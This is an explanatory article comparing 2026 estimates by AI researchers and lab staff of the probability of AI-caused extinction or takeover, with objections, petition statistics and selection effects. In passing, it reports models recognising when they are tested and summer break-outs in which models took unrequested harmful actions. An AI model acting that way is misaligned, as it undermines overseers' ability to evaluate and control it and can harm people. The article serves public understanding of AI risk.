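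Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and co-founded the non-profit Resolution, also took part in the project. He told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast". Klainerman, a mathematician who is sceptical of the whole subject, reports in a footnote to the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Irving puts the chance of human extinction at approximately 50%. Klainerman cites a recorded interview and notes that Irving specified no time horizon.

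The highest estimate, 70%, has the weakest source. Klainerman writes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI "reportedly" gave that figure for the risk within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He took this from BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. A day after the BeInCrypto report, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi ran a headline about an OpenAI safety expert warning of extinction within three years. The headline gives some support for the deadline but not for the 70%, and both outlets may have relied on the same statement.

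In October, Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), which drew on a recording of a summit. He added that this "depends on what we do next" and asked companies to slow their largest training runs.

| Person | Probability of extinction | Deadline | Condition | How it became public |
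|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Ten years | None stated | His own post |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported | Video interview, quoted by Reuters |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | Ten years | Depends on what people do next | Recorded summit session |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None reported | Recorded interview, cited by Klainerman |
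| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | News report, cited by Klainerman |

Only Hubinger and Turner estimated the chance of the same outcome by the same deadline, and they may not disagree, since Turner's one in three is above 10%. Irving's 50% is higher than Turner's figure, but a person could believe both if they thought there was a one-third chance of extinction in the next ten years and some further risk after that.

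Williams's 70% estimate assumes that governments and companies do not step in. If he thought there was an even chance that they would, his overall probability for the three years would be 35%, plus whatever risk he thought would remain after a slowdown. If the report is accurate, he is still far more pessimistic about the near future than Hubinger's wording requires, but by less than the difference between 70% and 10% suggests.

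### Christiano from 2023 to November 2026

Paul Christiano's estimates are more useful for tracking a change of mind, because he has published several and said what outcome each one covers and what it assumes. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". If "expect" has its usual meaning, he put the chance of permanent loss of control under that condition above 50%, but the statement gives no probability that most people would die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic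 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

He gave figures for this in mid-November, in public lectures and a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the lectures, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the podcast figures.

| Occasion | Probability | Event | Deadline | Assumption |
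|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimates | 22% | AI takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI | The efforts he expected people to make |
| November 2026 podcast | 10% | AI takeover | One year | None reported |
| November 2026 podcast | Near 50% | AI takeover | Three years | Labs take no proactive steps |
| November 2026 lectures | "A coin flip" | AI takeover | None stated | People build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
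| November 2026 lectures | "Maybe 20 percent" | Misaligned AI stops a person living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated |

Wilkins writes that a coin toss may be humanity's best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", but the quoted remark gives no date. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year at 10%. The 20% figure is for a much broader event, which could include someone's life falling apart because of a failed takeover or because of damage that misaligned AI does without gaining control. The two figures are therefore consistent.

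Most of the increase from 22% to a coin flip could come from the assumption that AI is built as fast and as easily as possible. In 2023 Christiano already put the chance at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, which is a similar assumption, though not an identical one.

His view of when to expect the danger has clearly changed. His 2023 deadline started from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that happened, but in November 2026 he gave sizeable probabilities for the next one and three calendar years, which reflects a new belief about how soon such AI could arrive. If the two podcast figures rest on the same assumption, they also imply that the risk rises steeply after the first year. A 10% risk in the first year and about 25% in each of the next two comes to roughly 50% over the three years. This fits his older view that takeover risk is concentrated soon after AI becomes powerful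 enough.

It is less clear whether he now thinks takeover is more likely overall. He said the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, which suggests an increase, but he gave no number to compare with the 22%. His 2023 list also had no equivalent of the "dead or enslaved" question. The 22% was for his expected case and the 50% is for one in which developers take few precautions, so reporting the remarks as a move from 22% to 50% would be misleading.

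The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presents Christiano's predictions as one of several reactions to METR's November report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he says people were right to move their predicted dates earlier, but worries that some overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He considers it realistic, although unlikely, that humanity could effectively lose control of its future that year. He also complains that much of the evidence had been available for months. If he is right, some of the sudden alarm in autumn 2026 was a late reaction to older news.

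### What the companies said

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon's claims, but both had already acknowledged parts of the problem. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved questions about safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

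Within about a week, Dario Amodei had published an essay asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman had agreed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). The US president and Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America could not pause because China would not.

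Both companies released new models that month despite the calls for restraint, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Irving thought the companies' idea of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot". He accused them of exaggerating how much the race is purely a coordination problem between rivals, because a company doing something very dangerous can slow down on its own.

None of these figures is an official probability. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former insiders testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Losing control is again a broader outcome than the extinction that Hubinger had in mind. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. A company might have good reasons not to adopt a figure on which its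 own staff disagree, but this leaves the public with estimates from individuals who volunteered them.

### The objection that the numbers rest on no data

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and aviation experts have a century of crashes to count. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is nothing comparable to calculate from. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting extinction "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses better than anyone else's. She argues that averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help, because the result is still baseless. She also cites Grace and colleagues' admission that AI researchers do not appear to forecast accurately across the range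 of questions in their survey.

Much of this is right. Hubinger's number is a judgment, even given his job, and nobody can derive 10% rather than 3% or 30% from the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of long-term risk.

The objection applies equally to low numbers. If nobody has the data to support 10%, nobody can support Yann LeCun's 0.01% either, or promise that extinction by 2030 will not happen. Grace defended her survey by arguing that governments have to act on some guess. Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to record it.

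There is also evidence about the risk, even with no past extinctions to count. Hubinger gave a reason that outsiders can examine when he said Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less trustworthy. The summer's break-outs showed that models can take harmful actions nobody asked for. This evidence bears on particular steps towards a catastrophe but does not produce a percentage. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts drew a more modest conclusion from the incidents and asked for tighter oversight instead of panic.

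Klainerman disputes one of those steps. He accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves, such as their training algorithms, but only within goals and tests that people set. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another as a living cell does. He argues that success with separate parts of AI research similarly does not show that a system could keep improving itself without people. He also asks how a process that optimises for a given target could invent an entirely new framework such as general relativity.

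Readers persuaded by Klainerman would lower their estimates of the probability of self-sustaining improvement and of extinction by that route. But METR estimated in its November report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This makes Klainerman's analogy with decades of slow progress in chemistry less convincing, though it does not refute him, because people still direct the research.

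### The objection that the warnings were marketing

Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. The timing in September encouraged them, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post either as calculated fear marketing by Anthropic or as a disastrous public relations blunder.

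Coxon's finances suggest that his warning was not marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns OpenAI equity, so he could in theory profit if his warning made investors more excited about AI in general. But in the same thread he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and encouraged lab researchers to demand different conditions, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

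Staff who remain at the companies have more to gain. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Nobody can test that offer, and Zeteo asked whether he would still feel that way once the share sale made him rich. The staff in Palisade's videos also insisted their concerns were sincere.

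The long history of these concerns is better evidence that they are sincere than the assurances of the people who hold them. David Krueger, who worked on the 2025 interviews about automating AI research, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the record on openparliament.ca. The concerns go back decades, to well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI at 5%, seven years before OpenAI was founded. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mainly desperate, because they expected to build something frightening within a few years and wanted someone to defuse the race.

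Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of either boasting or deep concern, because companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose risks, and lawyers have reason to include even remote ones.

Others question the warnings because the people giving them have roles at AI companies. Wilkins argues that Christiano undermines his own position by sitting on OpenAI's board, and asks why someone who feared extinction would not spend every hour trying to stop the company. Someone who believes the technology is coming anyway might think the board's safety committee is the best place to reduce the danger. Marks gives a similar reason for doing safety research at Anthropic. This reasoning is convenient for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company, but it may still be sincere.

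Marketing is a poor explanation for why so many researchers hold these beliefs, though it might help explain when executives mention them and how vaguely. Proof of a commercial motive would be a reason to give the speaker's word less weight, but it would not show that a figure was too high.

### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes, whether or not the executives believe what they say. She found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across political lines. She adds that the people who profit from AI are likely to also profit from investment in AI safety.

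Shendruk makes a similar case with examples from a database of more than 1,600 incidents. Scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman, and a man blackmailed a relative with sexual images he had made with AI. Marcus thinks a constant focus on the end of the world has made existing harms worse.

This objection is about attention, so it could be correct even if Hubinger's estimate were too low. Politicians have limited time, and television coverage of extinction can crowd out coverage of fraud. But the critics offer little evidence that this happened. Axios noted that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before they heard the extinction debate, and saw that discontent as the bigger political risk for the industry. The new fear may have added to the older complaints instead of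 replacing them.

Many AI researchers also worry about both. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, and their most common serious concern was misinformation. Some remedies would also help with both. The tighter oversight that Hall's security experts wanted after the summer's break-outs would help protect companies from today's AI-driven hacking and make it harder for a more capable system to escape unnoticed. But a government with time for only one measure might have to choose between limiting the largest training runs, which would not help the woman who lost her savings, and banning fake videos, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

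## How figures differ by employer and role

In 2021, MIRI staff gave higher estimates than safety researchers who named any other employer. This is the only difference between employers with fairly strong evidence. The impression that Anthropic's staff are more worried than people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is based on individual statements and on signatures to a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition is the largest source on lab staff, with 1,386 signatories, but it contains no probabilities.

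| Contrast | Evidence | Number of people | Same question? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI above other safety groups | 2021 survey | 5 and 22 | Yes | Fairly strong, for 2021 |
| Safety researchers above general ML researchers | 2021 and 2026 surveys, compared with AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 44 and 59, compared with 1,321 | Similar | Strong on direction, weak on size |
| Technical safety researchers above strategists | 2021 survey | 26 and 10 | Yes | Moderate, for misalignment only |
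| OpenAI's safety staff below other safety groups | 2021 survey | 6 and 21 | Yes | Weak |
| Frontier lab researchers more concerned than academics | 2025 interviews | 7 and 9 | Yes, but not about probabilities | Weak |
| Anthropic's staff above other labs' staff | Individual statements and signatures | A few people, and 533 signatories | No | An impression |
| Senior lab staff above junior staff | Individual remarks | A few people | No | An impression |
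| Capabilities researchers compared with safety researchers at the same lab | No figures | None | No | Unknown |

### Employers in the 2021 survey

Among the 27 people who named an employer, MIRI's five respondents gave the five highest answers to Bensinger's misalignment question. If answers were unrelated to employer, this would happen about once in 80,000 surveys, so chance is a poor explanation even with so few people. The 17 respondents who named no employer are a bigger problem than the small sample, since their answers ran as high as 95% and some may have come from equally pessimistic people at other organisations. Nobody has repeated the survey, so it also can't show what MIRI's staff believe now.

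Not every organisation concerned with safety had estimates as high as MIRI's. Open Philanthropy's four respondents averaged 35%, much closer to OpenAI's 21% than to MIRI's 80%. Conjecture's staff gave estimates close to MIRI's in 2023, but they were answering a different question.

OpenAI's six respondents averaged 21% on misalignment, while the 16 people at the other organisations, excluding MIRI, averaged about 31%. OpenAI's sample is so small that the gap would have disappeared if one of the six had answered 80% instead of 20%.

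Among people at universities, estimates seem to depend more on research subject than on employer. The 12 respondents from FHI and from CHAI or Berkeley, who all worked on long-term AI risk, gave a mean estimate of 29%. Academics in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, few of whom worked on safety, gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as people in industry. The questions differed, and comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the gap, but the mean for everyone who answered AI Impacts' general question was only about 16%.

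These sources provide little evidence about the frontier labs. Nobody in the 2021 survey named DeepMind or Anthropic as their employer. In the 2025 interviews, lab researchers saw a clearer path to self-improving AI than academics did, but there were too few participants to compare one lab with another.

### How many people at each lab signed the petition

In a July 2026 statement, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if necessary, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode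 AI, helped organise the statement.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. Anthropic has the most signatories even though it is a much smaller company than Google or Meta.

To turn these counts into rates, we need each company's headcount, and the available figures are from different dates. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026). Google DeepMind had 5,600 in September 2025, according to Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly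 200,000 in total, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz reproduces a separate calculation that the researcher Andrew Trask made using LinkedIn headcounts. Trask counted the signatures slightly after the saved copy was made, so his counts are a little higher.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Headcount used | Signing rate | Trask's rate |
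|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 | 10% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 4% to 7% | 3.3% |
| Google, if all signatories worked at DeepMind | 191 | 5,600 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Google, counting all of Alphabet | 191 | 200,000 | 0.1% | Not calculated |

LinkedIn probably overstates the headcounts. In July it listed 5,567 people at Anthropic, more than the company reported two months later, and 10,473 at OpenAI, well above that company's target for December. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, it had roughly 6,000 employees in late July and a signing rate between 5% and 6%. Anthropic was also growing quickly, so its July headcount was probably below 5,300 and its signing rate a little above 10%. On these figures, Anthropic's staff were about twice as likely to sign as OpenAI's, compared with three times as likely on Trask's percentages.

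Google's rate is the least certain. The list gives "Google" as the employer even for people outside DeepMind, including a security chief at Google Cloud, and DeepMind had probably grown since September 2025, so the rate for DeepMind alone is probably below 3.4%. Trask did not calculate a rate for Meta, which has the same problem. Its 62 signatories include a network engineer and someone who works on its virtual reality products.

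All these rates are for the end of July. Including later signers would raise each rate by about a fifth if they were spread across the companies in the same proportions. Anthropic has the highest rate whichever of these headcounts is used, but about nine in ten of its employees had not signed by 28 July.

### Why a signature is not a probability

The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, but it doesn't estimate that risk or say that losing control would mean extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the opening line, that a good future is "not guaranteed", was a mild way to describe a dispute over whether AI has a 2 to 20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the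 danger.

People with very different views signed. They include Evan Hubinger, who later put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and Marcus Williams, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody intervenes. But Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who also signed, wrote that he thought the most likely outcomes were good, and another signatory, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a hurried one during a crisis.

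Nearly all of the 70 public comments in the July copy give no probability of catastrophe. The commenters are also not a balanced sample of the signatories, since about one in five of Meta's signatories left a comment, compared with fewer than one in twenty of Anthropic's.

Signing also depends on what an employer will tolerate. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees at either company could therefore sign without opposing management, so their signatures are poor evidence of a revolt by worried staff.

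Signatories could hide their names, and 267 of the 1,134 did. The share was about 35% at Google, 24% at Anthropic and 18% at both OpenAI and Meta. Google's high share might mean that its staff felt less free to speak, but employers' tolerance can't fully explain the differences, because Anthropic staff hid their names more often than OpenAI staff even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed.

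People's decisions to sign also depend on what their colleagues do. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at all the labs, in the United States and China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish that shared knowledge. People with this aim have more reason to sign when they expect many others to sign, however likely they think a catastrophe is.

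Some people may also copy their colleagues. Lichtenberg calls this an information cascade, in which people see that many others have endorsed a belief and stop weighing their own judgement. He was writing about the public reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation, but the same could happen in an office where half the team has signed a letter. Each further signature would then be weaker evidence of what the signer independently believes.

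Because of these influences, staff at two companies can hold the same beliefs but sign at different rates. Suppose half the staff at each company put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and nobody else signs. If 20% of that group sign at one company and 6% at the other, the signing rates will be 10% and 3% of all staff.

Which company has more signatories depends heavily on the letter's subject. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI. An early count by Axios found more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. On the July letter, OpenAI had more, with 330 to Google's 191. The subjects were different and OpenAI's workforce had grown, so the reversal is unlikely to mean that OpenAI's staff had become more afraid of AI than Google's. People at each company probably cared about different issues or heard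 about the letters from different colleagues.

### The impression that Anthropic's staff are the most worried

The impression has other sources besides the signing rate. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought only Anthropic's staff had grasped the stakes. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei's estimate of 25% is also higher than Elon Musk's 10 to 20%, and Altman and Demis Hassabis have given no recent percentage.

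Figures from individual staff give a different order. The highest, 70%, came from Williams at OpenAI and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work there. Hubinger's "above 10%" is nearly the same minimum as the "10% or more" from Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, although Nanda's reported figure had no deadline. These figures come from too few people, and cover too many different outcomes and conditions, to be used to rank the three companies.

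The companies have also grown too quickly for older evidence to be much use. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes, so at least four in five of its September 2026 employees had joined since. When Chris Olah wrote in 2023 that opinions inside Anthropic varied widely, he was describing a small fraction of the present staff. Woo reports that Google DeepMind grew from 2,500 to 5,600 people in the two years before September 2025. New employees may share the founders' beliefs about risk, or may have come for the salary or the research, and no published survey shows which is more common.

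### Technical researchers and strategists

The best evidence on roles comes from Bensinger's 2021 survey, in which technical safety researchers' median estimate of the risk from misalignment was about twice that of strategists, though only ten strategists took part. Technical researchers may also have given higher answers because the survey asked about misaligned AI and too little technical research, the problems they study. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, policy people were slightly more worried than technical people about war and misuse, which Bensinger's misalignment question largely left out. A strategist who put misalignment at 15% and other AI catastrophes at 15% would have looked half as worried as a technical researcher who put the whole 30% on misalignment. The 2021 survey is therefore evidence that the two groups differ on misalignment, but not that they differ on AI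 risk as a whole.

### Capabilities researchers and other staff

No survey gives separate estimates for capabilities researchers, who work on making models more powerful. Many of AI Impacts' respondents do some form of this work, but most are not at frontier labs. The petition at least shows that concern extends beyond safety teams.

About 50 of the 867 named people on the July list give a job title clearly about safety. The number of safety staff must be higher, because many signatories give a generic title such as "Member of Technical Staff" or none at all. Jan Leike, for example, who used to co-lead OpenAI's superalignment team, is listed only as an employee of Anthropic. The anonymous signatories give no titles either, so readers can't tell from the list what share of signatories work outside safety.

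Several OpenAI signatories mention pretraining in their titles, and at least a dozen signatories across the companies work in sales, marketing or recruitment. Others include the head of Anthropic's coding product, a labour economist and a lawyer. One of the most alarmed comments came from Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, who called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

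Several people who train models also described their worries. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now partly wished they were harder to find.

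These comments show that some people outside safety research are worried too. They can't show how worried the average capabilities researcher is, because people who see little danger had less reason to sign and even less reason to write a comment.

### Executives and senior staff

Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned, but he gave no figures. The petition seems to support his claim, since its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind appears on the later list. Trask put the signing rate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined at 4%, and Mowshowitz notes that the rate among the best-known people was far higher.

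But Mowshowitz also thought the organisers had focused on senior staff when collecting signatures. If they approached a chief scientist personally while an ordinary engineer had to hear about the petition from a colleague, the chief scientist would be more likely to sign even if both were equally worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, senior and junior researchers gave similar answers. That survey covered the whole field, so it doesn't disprove what Marks said about the labs, but it doesn't support a general link between seniority and concern.

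Executives' estimates are even harder to compare with those of their staff. The published percentages come from a few executives who were answering different questions, and who also have investors and governments to consider when choosing a number.

### The missing survey of lab staff

No one appears to have published a representative survey of frontier lab staff on the probability of catastrophe. The closest substitutes cover the six OpenAI respondents from 2021, the eight members of DeepMind's alignment team who rated arguments in 2022, the handful of researchers Gladstone polled, and the seven lab researchers interviewed in 2025. Only the OpenAI and Gladstone respondents gave probabilities, and neither group was a random sample of employees.

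An AI company could fill much of this gap by asking a random sample of its employees AI Impacts' general question. If nearly everyone in the sample replied, 400 anonymous answers would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of employees who put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If several companies used the same wording and recorded each person's role, they could also test whether Anthropic's staff are more worried than other labs' staff, and whether safety researchers are more worried than the colleagues who train the models.

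## Why safety researchers and lab staff give higher figures

People who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely than others to take up safety work. A short calculation shows that this selection effect alone could produce the gap between safety researchers' estimates and those of ML researchers in general, but not that it did. Safety researchers also read different arguments, work among worried colleagues and answer differently worded questions. Lab staff have no reliable average estimate, because the only figures come from people who chose to speak or happened to be asked.

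*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the report on the 2026 Summit survey, gives a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The closest match among general ML researchers is AI Impacts' general question from 2023, but the two surveys were more than two years apart. The Summit question also covered catastrophes from any cause, which should raise the answers, and stopped at 2100, which should lower them. AI Impacts' hundred-year version of the question has a deadline closer to the Summit's. Rob Bensinger's 2021 misalignment question and AI Impacts' 2022 control question are closer to each other in date, though Bensinger's counted any drastic loss of the future's value. A preprint by Grace and colleagues gives all the AI Impacts means.

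| Safety researchers | General ML researchers | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Summit | 2023, general | 25% and 5% | 34% and 16.2% |
| 2026 Summit | 2023, hundred-year | 25% and 5% | 34% and 14.4% |
| 2021, misalignment | 2022, control | 30% and 10% | 40% and 20.5% |

The safety researchers' mean is roughly double that of general ML researchers in each comparison, and their median is three to five times as high. General ML researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, which could partly explain the first two gaps. However, their opinions changed little in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when the mean answer to the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

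### Selection into the field

Suppose that a researcher's chance of going into safety work is proportional to their estimate of the risk, p. Someone at 50% is then ten times as likely to enter as someone at 5%. The average estimate among entrants is E[p²]/E[p], where E means the average over everyone who might have entered. This is the same as:

mean among entrants = mean of the pool + (standard deviation of the pool)² / mean of the pool

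For the 2023 general question, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The formula gives 16.2 + 23²/16.2, or about 49%. It also gives about 49% for the hundred-year question, which has a mean of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 22.2 points. Both are well above the Summit's 34%, which the formula would give if the standard deviation were only 17 points.

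An invented pool of 100 researchers with almost the same mean and spread shows where the increase comes from.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers in the pool | Share of those who enter safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 6% |
| 10% | 25 | 16% |
| 30% | 15 | 28% |
| 80% | 10 | 50% |

The pool's mean is 16%, and the entrants' mean is 50%. The entrants' mean is higher because the ten most worried people make up half of the entrants, not because anyone has changed their mind.

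A cruder kind of selection comes closer to the Summit results. If the less worried half of ML researchers never considered safety work, and everyone in the other half were equally likely to take it up, safety researchers' answers would resemble those of the more worried half. The lower half of the answers lie between 0% and 5%, so the upper half must average between 27% and 32% for the overall mean to be 16.2%. The published interquartile range is 19 points, so the median of the upper half is between 19% and 24%. The Summit's mean of 34% and median of 25% are only slightly higher, and its lowest answer was 5%.

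Some of the spread in the ML survey is probably noise, since many respondents had thought little about the question and might have given a different number on another day. People choose careers based on their lasting beliefs, so noise makes selection weaker than the formula implies. But even if half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) were noise, the formula would still give about 33%.

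These calculations assume that safety researchers come from a pool with the same opinions as ML researchers in 2023, but many people in strategy, governance and grantmaking have other backgrounds. The calculations also assume that people form their estimates before they enter the field. If people instead entered at 16% and became more worried through their work, a survey of the field could find the same 34%.

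Career choices must also depend on pay, skills and the number of jobs, not only on fear. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, yet few of them worked on it.

Selection may also affect the comparison group, ML researchers. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason not to spend their life improving it, so the most worried people may never enter the field. That would lower the group's 5% median and widen the gap between it and the figures from safety researchers and lab staff.

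Selection could raise or lower the estimates of frontier lab staff. Some engineers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a company that is building it, while others may join in the hope of making it safer.

### A self-selected audience at Harvard

An audience at Harvard in March 2026 gave higher estimates than the Summit's guests, although few of its members were experts. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. The two reported the audience's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

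Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' general question, but they offered seven bands and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption probably raised the answers, since it ruled out government intervention.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. Only ten of the 89 described their knowledge of the arguments as expert, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. About half worked outside academia, and another 13 were retired.

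The audience was also more likely than other groups to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll, all of whom were asked the question in identical words. The age of those surveys may explain some of the gap, but a talk with that title was also likely to attract people who were already alarmed.

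A group can therefore average 50% without much expertise, and a high average doesn't by itself show that the group knows something others don't. Safety researchers have usually studied the subject for far longer than this audience had, so their figures may have a different origin.

### Knowledge of the arguments

If learning the arguments makes people worried, the people who know them best should be the most worried, and teaching the arguments to others should raise their estimates. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, though most of the associations were weak.

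At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well did not start with higher estimates than people who knew them slightly. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because people who know little about AI risk but spend an evening hearing about it are probably more worried than most people who know little. That could hide a real relationship between knowing the arguments and giving higher estimates.

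The event itself raised the mean by six points, to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. The effect was largest among the 15 who had known only a little, of whom nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten experts, two moved down and none moved up. Some people may also have felt they should give a higher answer after an hour with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

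AI Impacts ran a better-controlled test on about 570 Americans, described in Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, including a control, and then estimated it again. When the arguments came without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect, according to a commenter on the AI Impacts blog.

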